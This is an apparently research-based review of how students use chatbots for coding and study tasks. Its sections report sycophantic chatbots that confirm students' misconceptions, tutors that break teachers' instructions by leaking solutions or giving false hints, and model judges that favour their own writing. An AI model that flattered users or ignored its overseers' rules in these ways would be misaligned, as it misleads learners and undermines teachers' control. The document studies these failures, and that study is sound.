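A person who keeps updating their beliefs on examples from the real world will move towards the truth. But suppose they tell a chatbot their favoured hypothesis, *h*\*, and it chooses examples that fit, drawing them from P(*d* | *h*\*). If they do not know this, they will treat each example as fresh evidence and become more certain of *h*\*. Averaged over all the hypotheses that people might start with, their beliefs get no closer to the truth. This happens even to people with no bias towards their own ideas, if they wrongly assume that the chatbot chose its examples independently of *h*\*.

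Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 adults, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them more sequences. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it cannot show that the guess is too narrow, whereas 2-8-14 would. Suppose 50 sequences fit the narrow rule and 5,000 fit the true one. Someone who thinks the chatbot picked 8-10-12 at random will consider it a hundred times more probable under the narrow rule. But if the chatbot picked it to match their guess, it is no evidence for that guess.

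With random even sequences, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. With GPT-5.1's default behaviour, only 5.9 per cent did, about the same as the 8.4 per cent with a version told to confirm their guesses. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group but rose by 5 in the default group. With a version told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, 11.8 per cent found the rule, no worse than with the default, so a flattering tone was not necessary for the harm. The puzzle is abstract and most people finished within minutes, but the results show that a chatbot can mislead people in this way without being told to agree.

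### Disagreement as support

The low-sycophancy chatbot in the debugging study corrected misconceptions and directed students to other ideas. In the paper's example, the reply praises the student's idea before offering to correct some misconceptions. Novices may not question an idea that seems plausible to them, and open disagreement gives them a reason to reconsider. But students can reject the correction. One participant believed that the random forest could not be overfitting because the data had only six features. When the chatbot disagreed, the student ignored its suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

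The student could have checked this without trusting either side. A sample of the score display, evidently from that task, shows an F1 score for high earners of 0.78 on the training data and 0.13 on the test data. This gap is a classic sign of overfitting. A chatbot could ask what scores the student would expect if the model were not overfitting, then have them check the actual scores. Bo and colleagues do not report testing such prompts, but the prompts would give students practice in checking claims, which a correction alone does not.

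The chatbot could also offer rival diagnoses. One student said that the low-sycophancy chatbot "gave me ideas that I didn't think of before". In *Who's the Leader?*, though, ChatGPT sometimes answered broad questions with more than ten possible solutions, and students struggled to choose among them. Two rival explanations and a test that distinguishes them would probably be more useful to a beginner. For the wine model, the student could compare the effect of a stronger penalty with that of rescaling the features.

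Written guidance may be enough to make students reconsider their ideas, without a chatbot that argues with them. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, students who reflected on their own edited an average of 0.5 ideas, compared with 1.6 for those who followed written steps for considering conflicting interests and 1.9 for those who faced blunt objections from an AI agent. Both the written steps and the agent led to more edits than unguided reflection, and the difference between them was not significant. Design has no single right answer, so the study shows that objections can make students reconsider but not that they correct false beliefs.

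The low-sycophancy chatbot also had an advantage that most chatbots lack, because its first model worked from an answer key. The tutor in the block-building study had access to the solution too. A teacher can supply a key for a set exercise but not for every question a student might ask. Without one, a chatbot must work out what the student has misunderstood from signs that can be subtle. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) found in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* that models often miss a misconception when a pupil's faulty reasoning happens to produce the right answer.

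A chatbot that disagrees too readily would cause other problems. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), sycophancy is closely connected to a model's useful ability to adapt to new information, so reducing sycophancy risks weakening that ability. A student who correctly points out a mistake in the chatbot's code needs the chatbot to change its answer. In the debugging study, neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already right, but that study used the answer key.

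*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) illustrates both sides on a small scale. In July 2026, the free version of ChatGPT evaluated sets of chemistry results, five of which contained a planted error. It found three of the errors when asked only to evaluate the results, and the other two after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. Expressing doubt may therefore help, even when the student cannot say where the problem is. But ChatGPT also raised speculative concerns about a correct set of results. In one of the faulty sets, it recognised an error of scale but kept a conclusion that was valid only for the wrong scale.

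Correction helped students during the debugging task, but Bo and colleagues did not test whether students could later diagnose a model alone. Such a test would show whether correction is a scaffold in the full sense or helps only while the chatbot keeps providing it.

### How far ordinary chatbots agree

The debugging experiment exaggerated the contrast between its two chatbots. The high-sycophancy chatbot was instructed never to correct anyone, while the list of misconceptions made the other more corrective than ordinary GPT-4.1. The study did not include a standard chatbot, so the 45-point difference in improvement does not measure the harm one would do. The researchers also encouraged students to state their own hypotheses, because the two chatbots gave similar responses to open questions in pilot sessions. All the students came from one university and worked on one kind of problem, for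 about 15 minutes with each chatbot.

Tests still find sycophancy in newer models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so at least sometimes. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models' replies about personal and workplace conflicts and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most. That ranking may not hold for coursework.

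In the test closest to tutoring, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) scripted conversations in six subjects in which a student states a misconception, receives a reply and then presses the tutor to agree. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each agreed about 14 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed most often when the student pleaded not to be told they were wrong (18 per cent), and Claude when the student defended the mistake with advanced jargon (18 per cent). In computer science, GPT-5.2 agreed after 20 per cent of the pleas but under 2 per cent of the defences that used jargon.

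These rates may be too low, because a reply that politely accepts a mistake can look much like one that politely corrects it. The researchers used the same two models as judges, and GPT-5.2 did not flag any of its own replies as sycophantic. People settled the cases on which the judges disagreed. They also reviewed 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that ten were sycophantic. If that proportion held for all such replies, the overall rate would be nearer 23 per cent. The benchmark did not involve real learners, so it does not measure how much they would have been misled.

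As a precaution, students could write down what they think is wrong, ask the chatbot what might explain the scores without mentioning their own diagnosis, and then compare the two. They would still think for themselves, but would not give the chatbot an idea to endorse. The evidence on teaching people to do this is mixed. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults ranked items for survival scenarios with help from GPT-4o. People who started with worse rankings received worse advice. Some then watched a video that taught them to leave their assumptions out of prompts and ask for criticism and evidence. Afterwards, GPT-4o was less likely to put their wrong choices in the same positions, but it included about as many of those choices as before.

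## When students' own instructions are not followed

Students can avoid swaying a chatbot by keeping their own diagnosis out of the question. But they should include the assignment's rules, because a chatbot can follow only the rules it receives. When an answer breaks a rule, the problem may be the student's message or the model, and the answer alone rarely shows which.

### One broken rule, four causes

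Suppose a first-year assignment asks for a Python function, `spread(marks)`, that returns the difference between the highest and lowest marks in a list. Students must find both marks with their own loop and may not call built-in functions such as `max`, `min` or `sorted`. These invented exchanges show four ways a student can end up with a program that breaks the rule.

| What the student told the chatbot | What came back | Repair |
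|---|---|---|
| Asked for the function but never mentioned the rule | `return max(marks) - min(marks)` | State the rule |
| Added "write it from scratch" | `ordered = sorted(marks)`, then `return ordered[-1] - ordered[0]` | Name the forbidden functions and ask for a loop |
| Stated the rule in the first message and got a correct loop, then twenty messages later asked the chatbot to skip absent students | A new version ending in `return max(present) - min(present)` | Repeat the rule with the new request, or start a new chat with the whole task |
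| Stated the rule clearly in the same message as the request | A loop that finds the highest mark, then `return highest - min(marks)` | Point out the breach or try again, then check the code |

A chatbot has failed to follow an instruction if it breaks a rule the student stated clearly, whether just now or twenty messages ago, but not if the student never stated the rule. The student and the chatbot share responsibility for the vague request. Programmers often use "from scratch" to mean "without extra libraries", so the chatbot could reasonably call `sorted`, but it could have asked what the student meant.

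Copying the rule from the assignment sheet into the prompt may not be enough. Taken literally, "no built-in functions" also forbids `len` and `range`, which beginners use in many loops and which the teacher probably allows. A list of the forbidden functions is clearer for both the student and the model.

In an early study, missing details in prompts contributed to far more failures than ignored instructions did. Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Imperfect, Then What?*, watched 22 students build a web page with ChatGPT-4. Most knew little about web development. The researchers looked for the causes of 36 failures, some of which had several. Missing details contributed to 20 failures, ChatGPT losing track of the conversation to four, and ChatGPT ignoring explicit instructions to three. In four cases, students didn't know the words to describe what they needed. Two of them called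 a section of the page a "block" and got irrelevant answers because ChatGPT did not ask what they meant. The proportions are only a rough guide, since they depend on the researchers' judgment and models have changed since. Still, some students who complain in surveys about generic answers may be describing the effects of their own prompts.

### What beginners leave out

A much larger study, *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026), shows what students omit when they describe a program in plain language. It included more than 900 engineering students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. Each student saw a picture of a task with sample inputs and outputs and had to describe the task so that GPT-4o mini could write the program. The model received only the student's messages, and students could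 not edit its code.

One student carefully described a function that adds up the even numbers in a list but did not say what to call it. The model chose `sum_even_numbers`, but the tests required a function called `foo`. A short follow-up message fixed the name.

The researchers examined nearly 1,300 first prompts that had led to incorrect code. Depending on the problem, between 63 and 94 per cent did not state the return type (the kind of value the function produces), and between 36 and 90 per cent did not name the inputs. Only 7 to 33 per cent omitted the function's name. On a problem that involved sorting only part of a list, 93 per cent of the failed prompts did not adequately explain what the program should do.

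These figures describe failed prompts but do not show which omissions made them fail. The tests did not require specific input names, and a model can often infer the return type. Pădurean and colleagues did not analyse the prompts that worked first time, and those may have left out the same details. The number of omissions also had little relation to how many messages students needed (correlations between −0.02 and 0.19).

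An inadequate explanation of the task is more serious than a missing type. Prompts with this fault usually also contained irrelevant material, which Pădurean and colleagues interpret as a sign that the student had misunderstood the problem. A student who wrongly thinks the program should sort the whole list can say so clearly and get exactly that. Advice on phrasing will not help this student, who needs to look at the sample inputs and outputs again.

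Students most often said they had recovered from a failed prompt by clarifying their request, and many had gone back to the picture. Fewer had studied the failed tests or traced the faulty code. Some pasted the failed tests into the chat and let the model correct itself, which can produce a working program without showing the student what the prompt lacked. Almost everyone whose first prompt failed eventually solved the three easier problems. On the three harder ones, the success rates were 75, 60 and 44 per cent, although students needed to solve only one of these for their marks and some stopped there.

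According to *Interactions with Prompt Problems* (2024), graduate students in an exploratory study from March 2023 often began with vague prompts and, when the generated code failed, sent further messages instead of rewriting the original prompt. This is a natural way to use a chat, but it scatters the requirements over several messages.

### The same task in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of scattering requirements in this way. They collected 600 tasks of six kinds: writing Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, solutions to arithmetic problems, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. They gave each task to 15 models in three forms. The first was the original request. The second listed the same information in pieces in a single message. In the third, another language model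 played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. If the model receives the melting rate last, it may already have divided 60 by 20 and answered 3 hours. If it starts the calculation again, it will reach 5. If it adjusts the earlier answer instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them. That gives 4.2 hours, which is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

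On average, scores fell by 39 per cent when the pieces arrived one at a time. This is a relative drop. GPT-4.1's score on Python tasks, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6, or by about a quarter. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording itself lowered scores only slightly. Even splitting a task over two messages caused trouble for both models tested this way.

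The conversations suggest why the models missed instructions. They tended to propose a full solution before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that solution when later messages contradicted it. Their answers grew longer as they added to earlier attempts, and they gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so they could miss a requirement from the middle.

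The models' consistency suffered much more than their best performances. The researchers ran every task ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores, which represents a good run, with the 10th, which represents a bad one. The 90th percentile fell by 16 per cent, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100. A student who makes a reasonable request and gets a poor answer could therefore get a much better one by starting the conversation again.

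The user in these conversations was simulated, and real students might object to a wrong assumption sooner. But the simulated user always supplied every requirement by the end, while many of the Auckland students left some out of their first prompts.

### Unreliable models or ambiguous requests

Newer models still have this weakness, to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Philippe Laban's team repeated the test on recent models and found a 33 per cent drop in accuracy, down from 39 per cent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

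*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. When the tasks came in pieces rather than whole, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by between 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.22 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 did best on whole tasks but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna when they came in pieces, so a high score on complete requests does not guarantee that a model handles scattered ones well.

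The same study also tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its final answer worse. The researchers replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.03 on average. They rose by 0.22 on commands for other software but fell by 0.13 on Python tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained a useful draft of the program. About half of the conversations that had ended in a wrong answer now ended in a right one, but 15 per cent of the successful ones now failed. A student who starts a new chat may therefore want to copy in any code that already works.

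Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the main cause is ambiguity about what the user wants. Developers train models to be helpful, and users expect an answer more than a string of questions, so an early guess is a sensible response to an incomplete request. The model guesses what a typical user would want. Liu and colleagues separate this guess from the model's ability to do the task:

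P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

Here *R* is the reply, *C* is the conversation so far, and the sum runs over the possible intentions *I*. The first factor is the probability that the model gives that reply when the intention is known, and the second is the probability it assigns to that intention given the conversation. Suppose a model solves a fully stated task 95 per cent of the time but assigns the student's real intention a probability of only 60 per cent. If every other interpretation leads to a wrong program, the model will succeed 57 per cent of the time. A more capable model can solve fully stated tasks more often, but it cannot recover an intention that the conversation does not reveal.

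On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90 per cent to 48.5 when the pieces of a request came one at a time. Liu and colleagues then had another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using guidelines drawn from a few earlier failures and successes. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6. Rewriting also raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 73.9, while a plain summary reached only 54.7 and a memory tool that retrieved earlier facts reached only 56.5.

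The result is good evidence for making complete requests but weaker evidence that ambiguity is the main cause. The simulated user had stated every requirement by the end of each conversation, and Laban and Hayashi found that models did well when given the same pieces in one message. Ambiguity can explain a model's bad first guess, but not why the model keeps relying on that guess after the user supplies the missing information. Liu and colleagues' argument applies more directly to a student who never mentions the rule against built-in functions. Rewriting the chat cannot supply that rule if it appears only on the assignment sheet.

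Wording may matter more for chatbots that answer from course documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) turned 750 questions into conversational clues and tested systems that base their answers on retrieved documents. For some systems, the rewording caused much of the drop in performance, even before the clues were spread over several messages. A student using such a system may need to restate the question precisely as well as completely.

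### A rule stated fifty messages ago

A model can also stop following a rule that was complete from the start. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-message conversations in which the user gave a rule about the form or style of the answers, such as a ban on pronouns, and then asked a series of questions. They tested 11 models, most of them openly available. By the last message, the share of replies that followed a single rule had fallen by 26 per cent on average. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by up to 12 per cent.

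More rules made the decline steeper. The share of replies that followed all the current rules fell by 38 per cent when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63 per cent when the user added them one at a time. A student who starts with "no built-in functions" and later adds rules for naming and comment style is creating the second, harder kind of conversation.

When a new rule replaced the old one, models followed it about as well as they had followed the first rule at the start. This suggests that repeating an old rule with a new request could help, although Canaverde and colleagues tested replacing rules rather than repeating them. Their rules were also about prose, so compliance may decline at a different rate for code.

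### Proving programs correct with ChatGPT

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer writes a specification of what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and the checker tries to prove that the code meets it for every permitted input.

In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) gave 14 master's students at the University of Porto two Dafny problems, with up to 30 minutes for each. Each student could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, on only one of the problems. They averaged 17.39 out of 20 with it and 9.36 without it, a difference of 8.03 points. The paper's text gives the difference as 5.04, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, 4.59 to 11.47, is centred on 8.03. All 14 passed with ChatGPT and only five without it.

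These scores measure what students could produce with help, which may differ from what they learned. One student wrote no code without ChatGPT and scored 19 with it, but had little confidence in the solution.

ChatGPT needed context because each method, or named operation, depended on the rest of its class, the surrounding code that defines the data and the conditions it must satisfy. Twelve students pasted the full class into at least one prompt. One student repeatedly left out information about the class, so ChatGPT guessed the surrounding code incorrectly. But supplying context cannot explain much of the variation in scores, since all five of the highest scorers and four of the five lowest did it.

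The five highest scorers differed more in how they divided the work. Three asked ChatGPT to concentrate on a single method, compared with two of the other nine students. Two began with partial solutions of their own, which nobody else did. Only one told ChatGPT which approach to take, compared with six of the other nine. Such directions sometimes made the answers worse. One student kept asking for lemmas, which are facts proved first for use in a larger proof, and received increasingly complicated answers that did not address the original error.

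These comparisons involve so few students that they can only suggest what works. Students are more likely to propose a new approach when they are already stuck, so their directions may be as much a result of failure as a cause of it. A narrower direction did help one student, who asked which variable could replace the one causing an error and then made the change by hand.

The study also shows that it can be hard to tell whether the model or the student has failed. One student pasted in the whole file with the words "solve this" and got correct solutions to both parts of the problem. Another sent a similar prompt and also got a correct solution, but lacked the knowledge to recognise it and told ChatGPT to change the code.

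### Why correct code can still break the rules

As in the sorting exercise described earlier, tests of a program's output cannot detect a forbidden function. A proof checker like Dafny's cannot either, because it also checks only what the program does. The version of `spread` that uses `max` and `min` gives the same result as a correct loop for every list of marks, so both meet the same specification.

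Tests do catch ignored instructions that affect how they run the program, such as the wrong function name in the Auckland study. A specification also has to state the right requirement. If a student asks Dafny only to prove that the result of `spread` is never negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass. This is a risk when ChatGPT writes the specification too. In the Porto problems that required both code and a specification, students using ChatGPT scored almost 3 points lower on the specification.

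To catch forbidden functions, a student or teacher must read the program's code or change the conditions under which it runs. In Python, a student can put the line `max = min = sorted = None` at the top of the file while testing. Any later call to one of those functions stops the program with an error message, just as a call to an invented method would. The student must remove the line before handing in the work. The line also doesn't block `marks.sort()`, which also sorts a list, so the student still has to read the code.

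### Restarting, checklists and questions

Laban and Hayashi recommend starting a new chat with all the requirements in one message. They tested this kind of restatement in simulations but not with students. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the four kinds of task with a definite right answer.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
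| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message, then a full restatement in the same chat | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |

Restating everything in the same chat recovered about half of what the models had lost, while giving everything in a single message with no history recovered nearly all of it, presumably because the models' earlier guesses remain in the old chat. Laban and Hayashi suggest that students ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat. Students should first compare the summary with the assignment sheet, because it may omit a rule and cannot include one they never mentioned.

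Rewording a request without restarting has been less successful. In Tie and colleagues' study, clarifying the prompt led to a helpful answer in 14 of 22 cases, adding code or a screenshot in 8 of 15, and breaking the task into smaller parts in 12 of 23. Students chose these fixes themselves and used them for different problems, so the figures cannot show which works best.

A requirements checklist could help students who don't realise that a rule needs stating. For the marks task, it might cover the function's name, inputs and return value, and any functions it must not use. Two trials concern related training, which differs from a checklist that students fill in before each request. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) randomly assigned novices to practise writing requirements or to receive standard prompting training, and assessed both their requirements and the model's output.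 *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) compared a 45-minute lesson on structuring and debugging prompts with an ordinary programming session for engineering students.

Pădurean and colleagues propose three more structured supports, none of which they tested. In one, students assemble a prompt from ready-made fragments, some of them irrelevant. For `spread`, the fragments might include "use one loop" and "return the highest mark minus the lowest", along with the distractor "put the marks in order first". Choosing between them would make students think about what the task requires. Another is a template with blanks for the necessary details. The teacher gradually removes the template, which is closer to the original idea of a scaffold than a permanent form would be.

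The third is a program that checks a prompt for completeness before the model generates any code. It could alert a student to a missing return type or offer a hint. But a request for `spread` can look complete even if it leaves out the rule against built-in functions, so the checker would also need the assignment sheet. A teacher could instead give the rule to the chatbot, though chatbots break teachers' instructions too.

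Finally, a model can wait or ask questions before it answers, and developers can train it to wait. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training the small model Llama-3.1-8B to wait until a request was complete raised its success rate on tasks given in pieces from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, similarly reward a model for judging whether it has enough information to solve the problem.

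These experiments used simulated conversations in which the missing information eventually arrived. A student who has forgotten the rule against built-in functions will not mention it unless prompted, so a model that asks, "Are there any functions you may not use?" is more useful to that student than one that waits. Students can ask the model to pose such questions, as a few in Ibitoye and Popoola's survey did, but none of these studies tests whether beginners get better programs that way. Liu and colleagues object that users generally want an immediate answer, but the objection is weaker in a course, where students are also learning to work out what a task requires.

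## Tutoring software that breaks the teacher's instructions

Students may forget to mention a rule, so the teacher can put it in the course chatbot's system prompt, which the model receives with every question. But the model can still break the rule, and the teacher is not there to notice.

### A ladder of hints

In *TutorTrace*, Barron, Tang and colleagues (2026) reproduce the full system prompt of a GPT-4o tutor that they used in two introductory Python courses. With each question, the model receives the task, the student's current code, the test results and the conversation so far. The system prompt sets three levels of help.

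In one task, students had a list called `grade_book`, which contained a list of test scores for each pupil. They had to change the first pupil's third score to 80. Suppose a student writes `grade_book[1][3] = 80` and gets an error because Python counts positions from zero. The replies in this table are invented.

| Level | What the tutor may do | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Ask one question that directs attention to the relevant part, without a hint | Whose scores does `grade_book[1]` contain? |
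| 2. Conceptual hint | Name the concept without showing any syntax, then ask a question | Python counts list positions from zero. What position does that give the third score? |
| 3. Partial pseudocode | Outline the current step in informal code, with blanks for all specific values | In list ___, set item ___ to ___. Which numbers belong in the blanks? |

The tutor must never write runnable code. It starts at the first level for each new concept and moves up one level when the student has made no progress. The tutor in the block-building study added help in much the same way.

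The ladder requires each reply to stay at the right level, deal with a single step, contain only one question, be no more than a few sentences long, refer to the student's own code and include no runnable code. If the model followed each of these six rules 98 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, as they nearly were in Vasileva's tests, about one reply in nine would still break at least one rule. The model must also judge whether the student has made progress, which is harder than checking a reply's length.

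A teacher's rules can also conflict. In one session, the researchers added a note about what the student had been doing. It included an instruction to stay at the same level if the student had changed nothing since the last reply. It usually also included an instruction to suggest a next action, in pseudocode with blanks if code was involved. But level 1 allows no hints, and pseudocode belongs to level 3. Barron and colleagues refined the system prompt in pilot tests until the model followed it consistently, but they do not report how often the tutor followed it in the courses.

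### A false hint and an early answer

A tutor can fail an ordinary student by giving a false hint. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023) describes a student whose program was meant to print a list in reverse but started one position past the end. GPT-3.5 correctly pointed this out, but then told the student to remove an extra closing brace that didn't exist. A student who followed both suggestions would fix the original error and create a new one. An experienced programmer can count braces in seconds, but a beginner might well conclude that the first correction was wrong.

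A wrong hint is in one way harder to catch than a wrong solution. A student can run a complete program immediately to see whether it works, but can test a hint only after writing code that uses it. If that code fails, the mistake could be in the hint or in the student's own work.

A tutor can also fail a student by giving a correct answer too soon. If it answers the first question about the grade book with `grade_book[0][2] = 80`, the code passes the test, but the student no longer has to work out how Python indexing works. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tutoring models, counts an answer as given away if the tutor states any part of the final answer, or a key intermediate result, that the student was supposed to derive. For 2 × 12, this includes stating "20 + 4". The tutor can still confirm something the student has already worked out.

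*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that the same text can break the teacher's rule during an exercise and be proper help in a worked solution afterwards. A filter that checks only the wording cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper proposes separating the decision about what to reveal from the writing of the reply. One component chooses the type of help. A gate decides whether the tutor may disclose protected information, and withholds the answer if it may not. Another component writes the reply.

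### Full solutions despite a ban

The false hint about the brace comes from a study of 150 requests for help in an introductory programming course. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the exercise and the student's code, asked for suggestions, and told it not to include a model solution, corrected code or automated tests. Of its replies, 65 per cent included something close to a model solution, and 48 per cent described at least one problem that did not exist.

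GPT-3.5 never wrote automated tests, but a request for help with faulty code hardly calls for them. The most direct answer is the corrected program, so the ban on solutions conflicted with the rest of the request, much as a ban on `sorted` does in a sorting exercise. The researchers considered fewer than ten of the 150 replies fit to give to students unedited.

Developers soon stopped relying on a single instruction. *CodeHelp* (2023), a tool for programming classes, made a second request to a model to remove the code from each reply. Its developers could not find a prompt that made the cheaper of two OpenAI models do this reliably, but the more expensive one succeeded in nearly all cases.

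Models have also become better at obeying such a ban. In *EduGuard*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o-mini to guide students without doing their work for them, and it gave the answer away on 23 per cent of the questions where that was forbidden. The two studies used different questions and definitions, so the drop from 65 to 23 per cent is only a rough measure of progress. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the best current models may do better.

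Some failures are harder to define as a breach of the teacher's instructions. In *MUSE*, Cen and Sonkar (2026) tested four openly available models as tutors on 150 programming problems, each with several valid solutions. Simulated students proposed a workable approach that differed from the one the tutor had first favoured. The tutors supported the student's approach, or gave advice that suited any approach, in only 28 to 59 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the set-up. In the rest, they steered the student towards a different solution. Such a reply may contain no code, so a filter for complete solutions would miss it, but the student still loses the chance to finish their own idea.

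### Study advice that departs from its prompt

Teachers may not want to read every reply, so several groups have tried using a second model to check the first. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding*, tested this on advice about how to study. In their study, 66 Australian pupils aged 12 to 15 had 45 minutes to read a set of texts about AI and medicine and write a short essay. Software recorded their clicks and keystrokes and translated them into 15 study activities, such as checking the time, highlighting a passage or rereading the task.

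The researchers divided part of the session into seven-minute periods. For each period, they listed the activities that distinguished the most successful third of the pupils from the least successful third. They then gave a model this list and told it which activities a particular pupil had done enough or too little of. The model had to write one paragraph of advice, in at most 100 words, recommending activities from the list. Three models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro) each wrote 198 paragraphs. The pupils never saw this advice.

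Qian and colleagues count breaches of this prompt as hallucinations. They follow a classification in which a model hallucinates when it contradicts itself, the facts or its input. The instructions are part of the input, so ignoring them counts too. This makes some sense for study advice, which is rarely true or false in itself. "Check the timer", for example, is the wrong advice for a pupil who has been checking it all along, even though it states nothing false. Qian and colleagues distinguish four kinds of breach, shown here with examples based on their task.

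| Breach | Example |
|---|---|
| The advice misses its target | It tells a pupil to highlight more, although the data show enough highlighting |
| The format is wrong | It has two paragraphs instead of one |
| It conflicts with information in the prompt | It takes "translating", which here means turning the reading into one's own text, as translation between languages |
| It breaks another instruction | It uses an internal code such as O.T.2 for an activity |

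By this report's definitions, all four are instruction-following failures, and the third can also be a hallucination. They need different repairs, since advice with two paragraphs only has to be reformatted, while advice that praises a pupil for something they never did contains a false statement that has to be corrected.

Two specialists at first agreed no more often than chance would predict on which paragraphs obviously broke the teacher's instructions. After they discussed their disagreements and wrote more detailed rules, they agreed on every paragraph. They then found obvious breaches in 29 of 144 paragraphs by GPT-3.5-Turbo, 19 of 144 by Gemini-Pro and none of 144 by GPT-4-Turbo.

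### How well a second model finds the breaches

The first check was for advice that missed its target. A model read each paragraph without seeing the original prompt and listed the study activities it recommended. Software can then compare this list with what the prompt asked for. GPT-4-Turbo's lists matched the specialists' judgements 93 per cent of the time. That figure flatters the model, because most paragraphs leave out most activities, so even careless lists would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

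κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With a separate request, GPT-4-Turbo's kappa was 0.81, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 64 per cent agreement. The two specialists' kappa with each other was about 0.87. When GPT-4-Turbo had to report on its own advice in the same reply, its kappa was only 0.46.

This check matters because the obvious breaches were only a small part of the problem. GPT-4-Turbo had none, but the specialists found that the prompt called for only 61 per cent of the activities it recommended. Another 16 per cent were activities the pupil had already done enough of, and 23 per cent were irrelevant. The prompt called for 36 per cent of the activities Gemini-Pro recommended. A teacher who skimmed GPT-4-Turbo's fluent, well-formatted paragraphs would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

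In the second check, a model judged which of two paragraphs written for the same pupil was better. Qian and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs in which only one paragraph contained an obvious breach. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the paragraph without the breach 70 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro did no better than chance.

A preference for its own writing probably explains much of GPT-4-Turbo's result. It had written none of the faulty paragraphs but 48 of the 80 clean ones. Across the whole study, it chose its own paragraphs over another model's about 76 per cent of the time, far more often than the other two judges chose them. A judge that favoured GPT-4-Turbo's paragraphs at that rate in those 48 pairs and chose at random in the other 32 would score about 66 per cent. Some of that preference may reflect better advice, but the test cannot show that GPT-4-Turbo recognised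 the breaches. The specialists had also seen GPT-4-Turbo's own assessments while labelling the paragraphs, which could have brought their labels closer to its judgements.

The judges had other weaknesses. GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict in 29 per cent of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two paragraphs. All three judges tended to choose paragraphs that exceeded the word limit set in the prompt, although GPT-4-Turbo did so only slightly.

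Qian and colleagues did not use the checks to filter or rewrite any advice, so they do not report how much the checks would reduce errors. Their figures roughly suggest that when one of two paragraphs is faulty, GPT-4-Turbo as the judge would deliver the faulty one 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random choice. If both are faulty, the judge still has to choose one of them.

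### What carries over to technical courses

The pupils were writing essays, and the advice was about their study habits. Some of the method should work equally well in a programming or statistics course. A second model could classify a TutorTrace reply into one of the three levels and compare that with the level the student had reached. It could also check the reply for a second question or for code that runs.

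The high agreement with specialists probably does not extend to judgments about subject matter. Checking whether a paragraph mentions the timer takes little more than careful reading. Checking whether a hint about a loop is true requires working out what the code does, and judging whether the hint gives too much away requires knowing what the student already understands.

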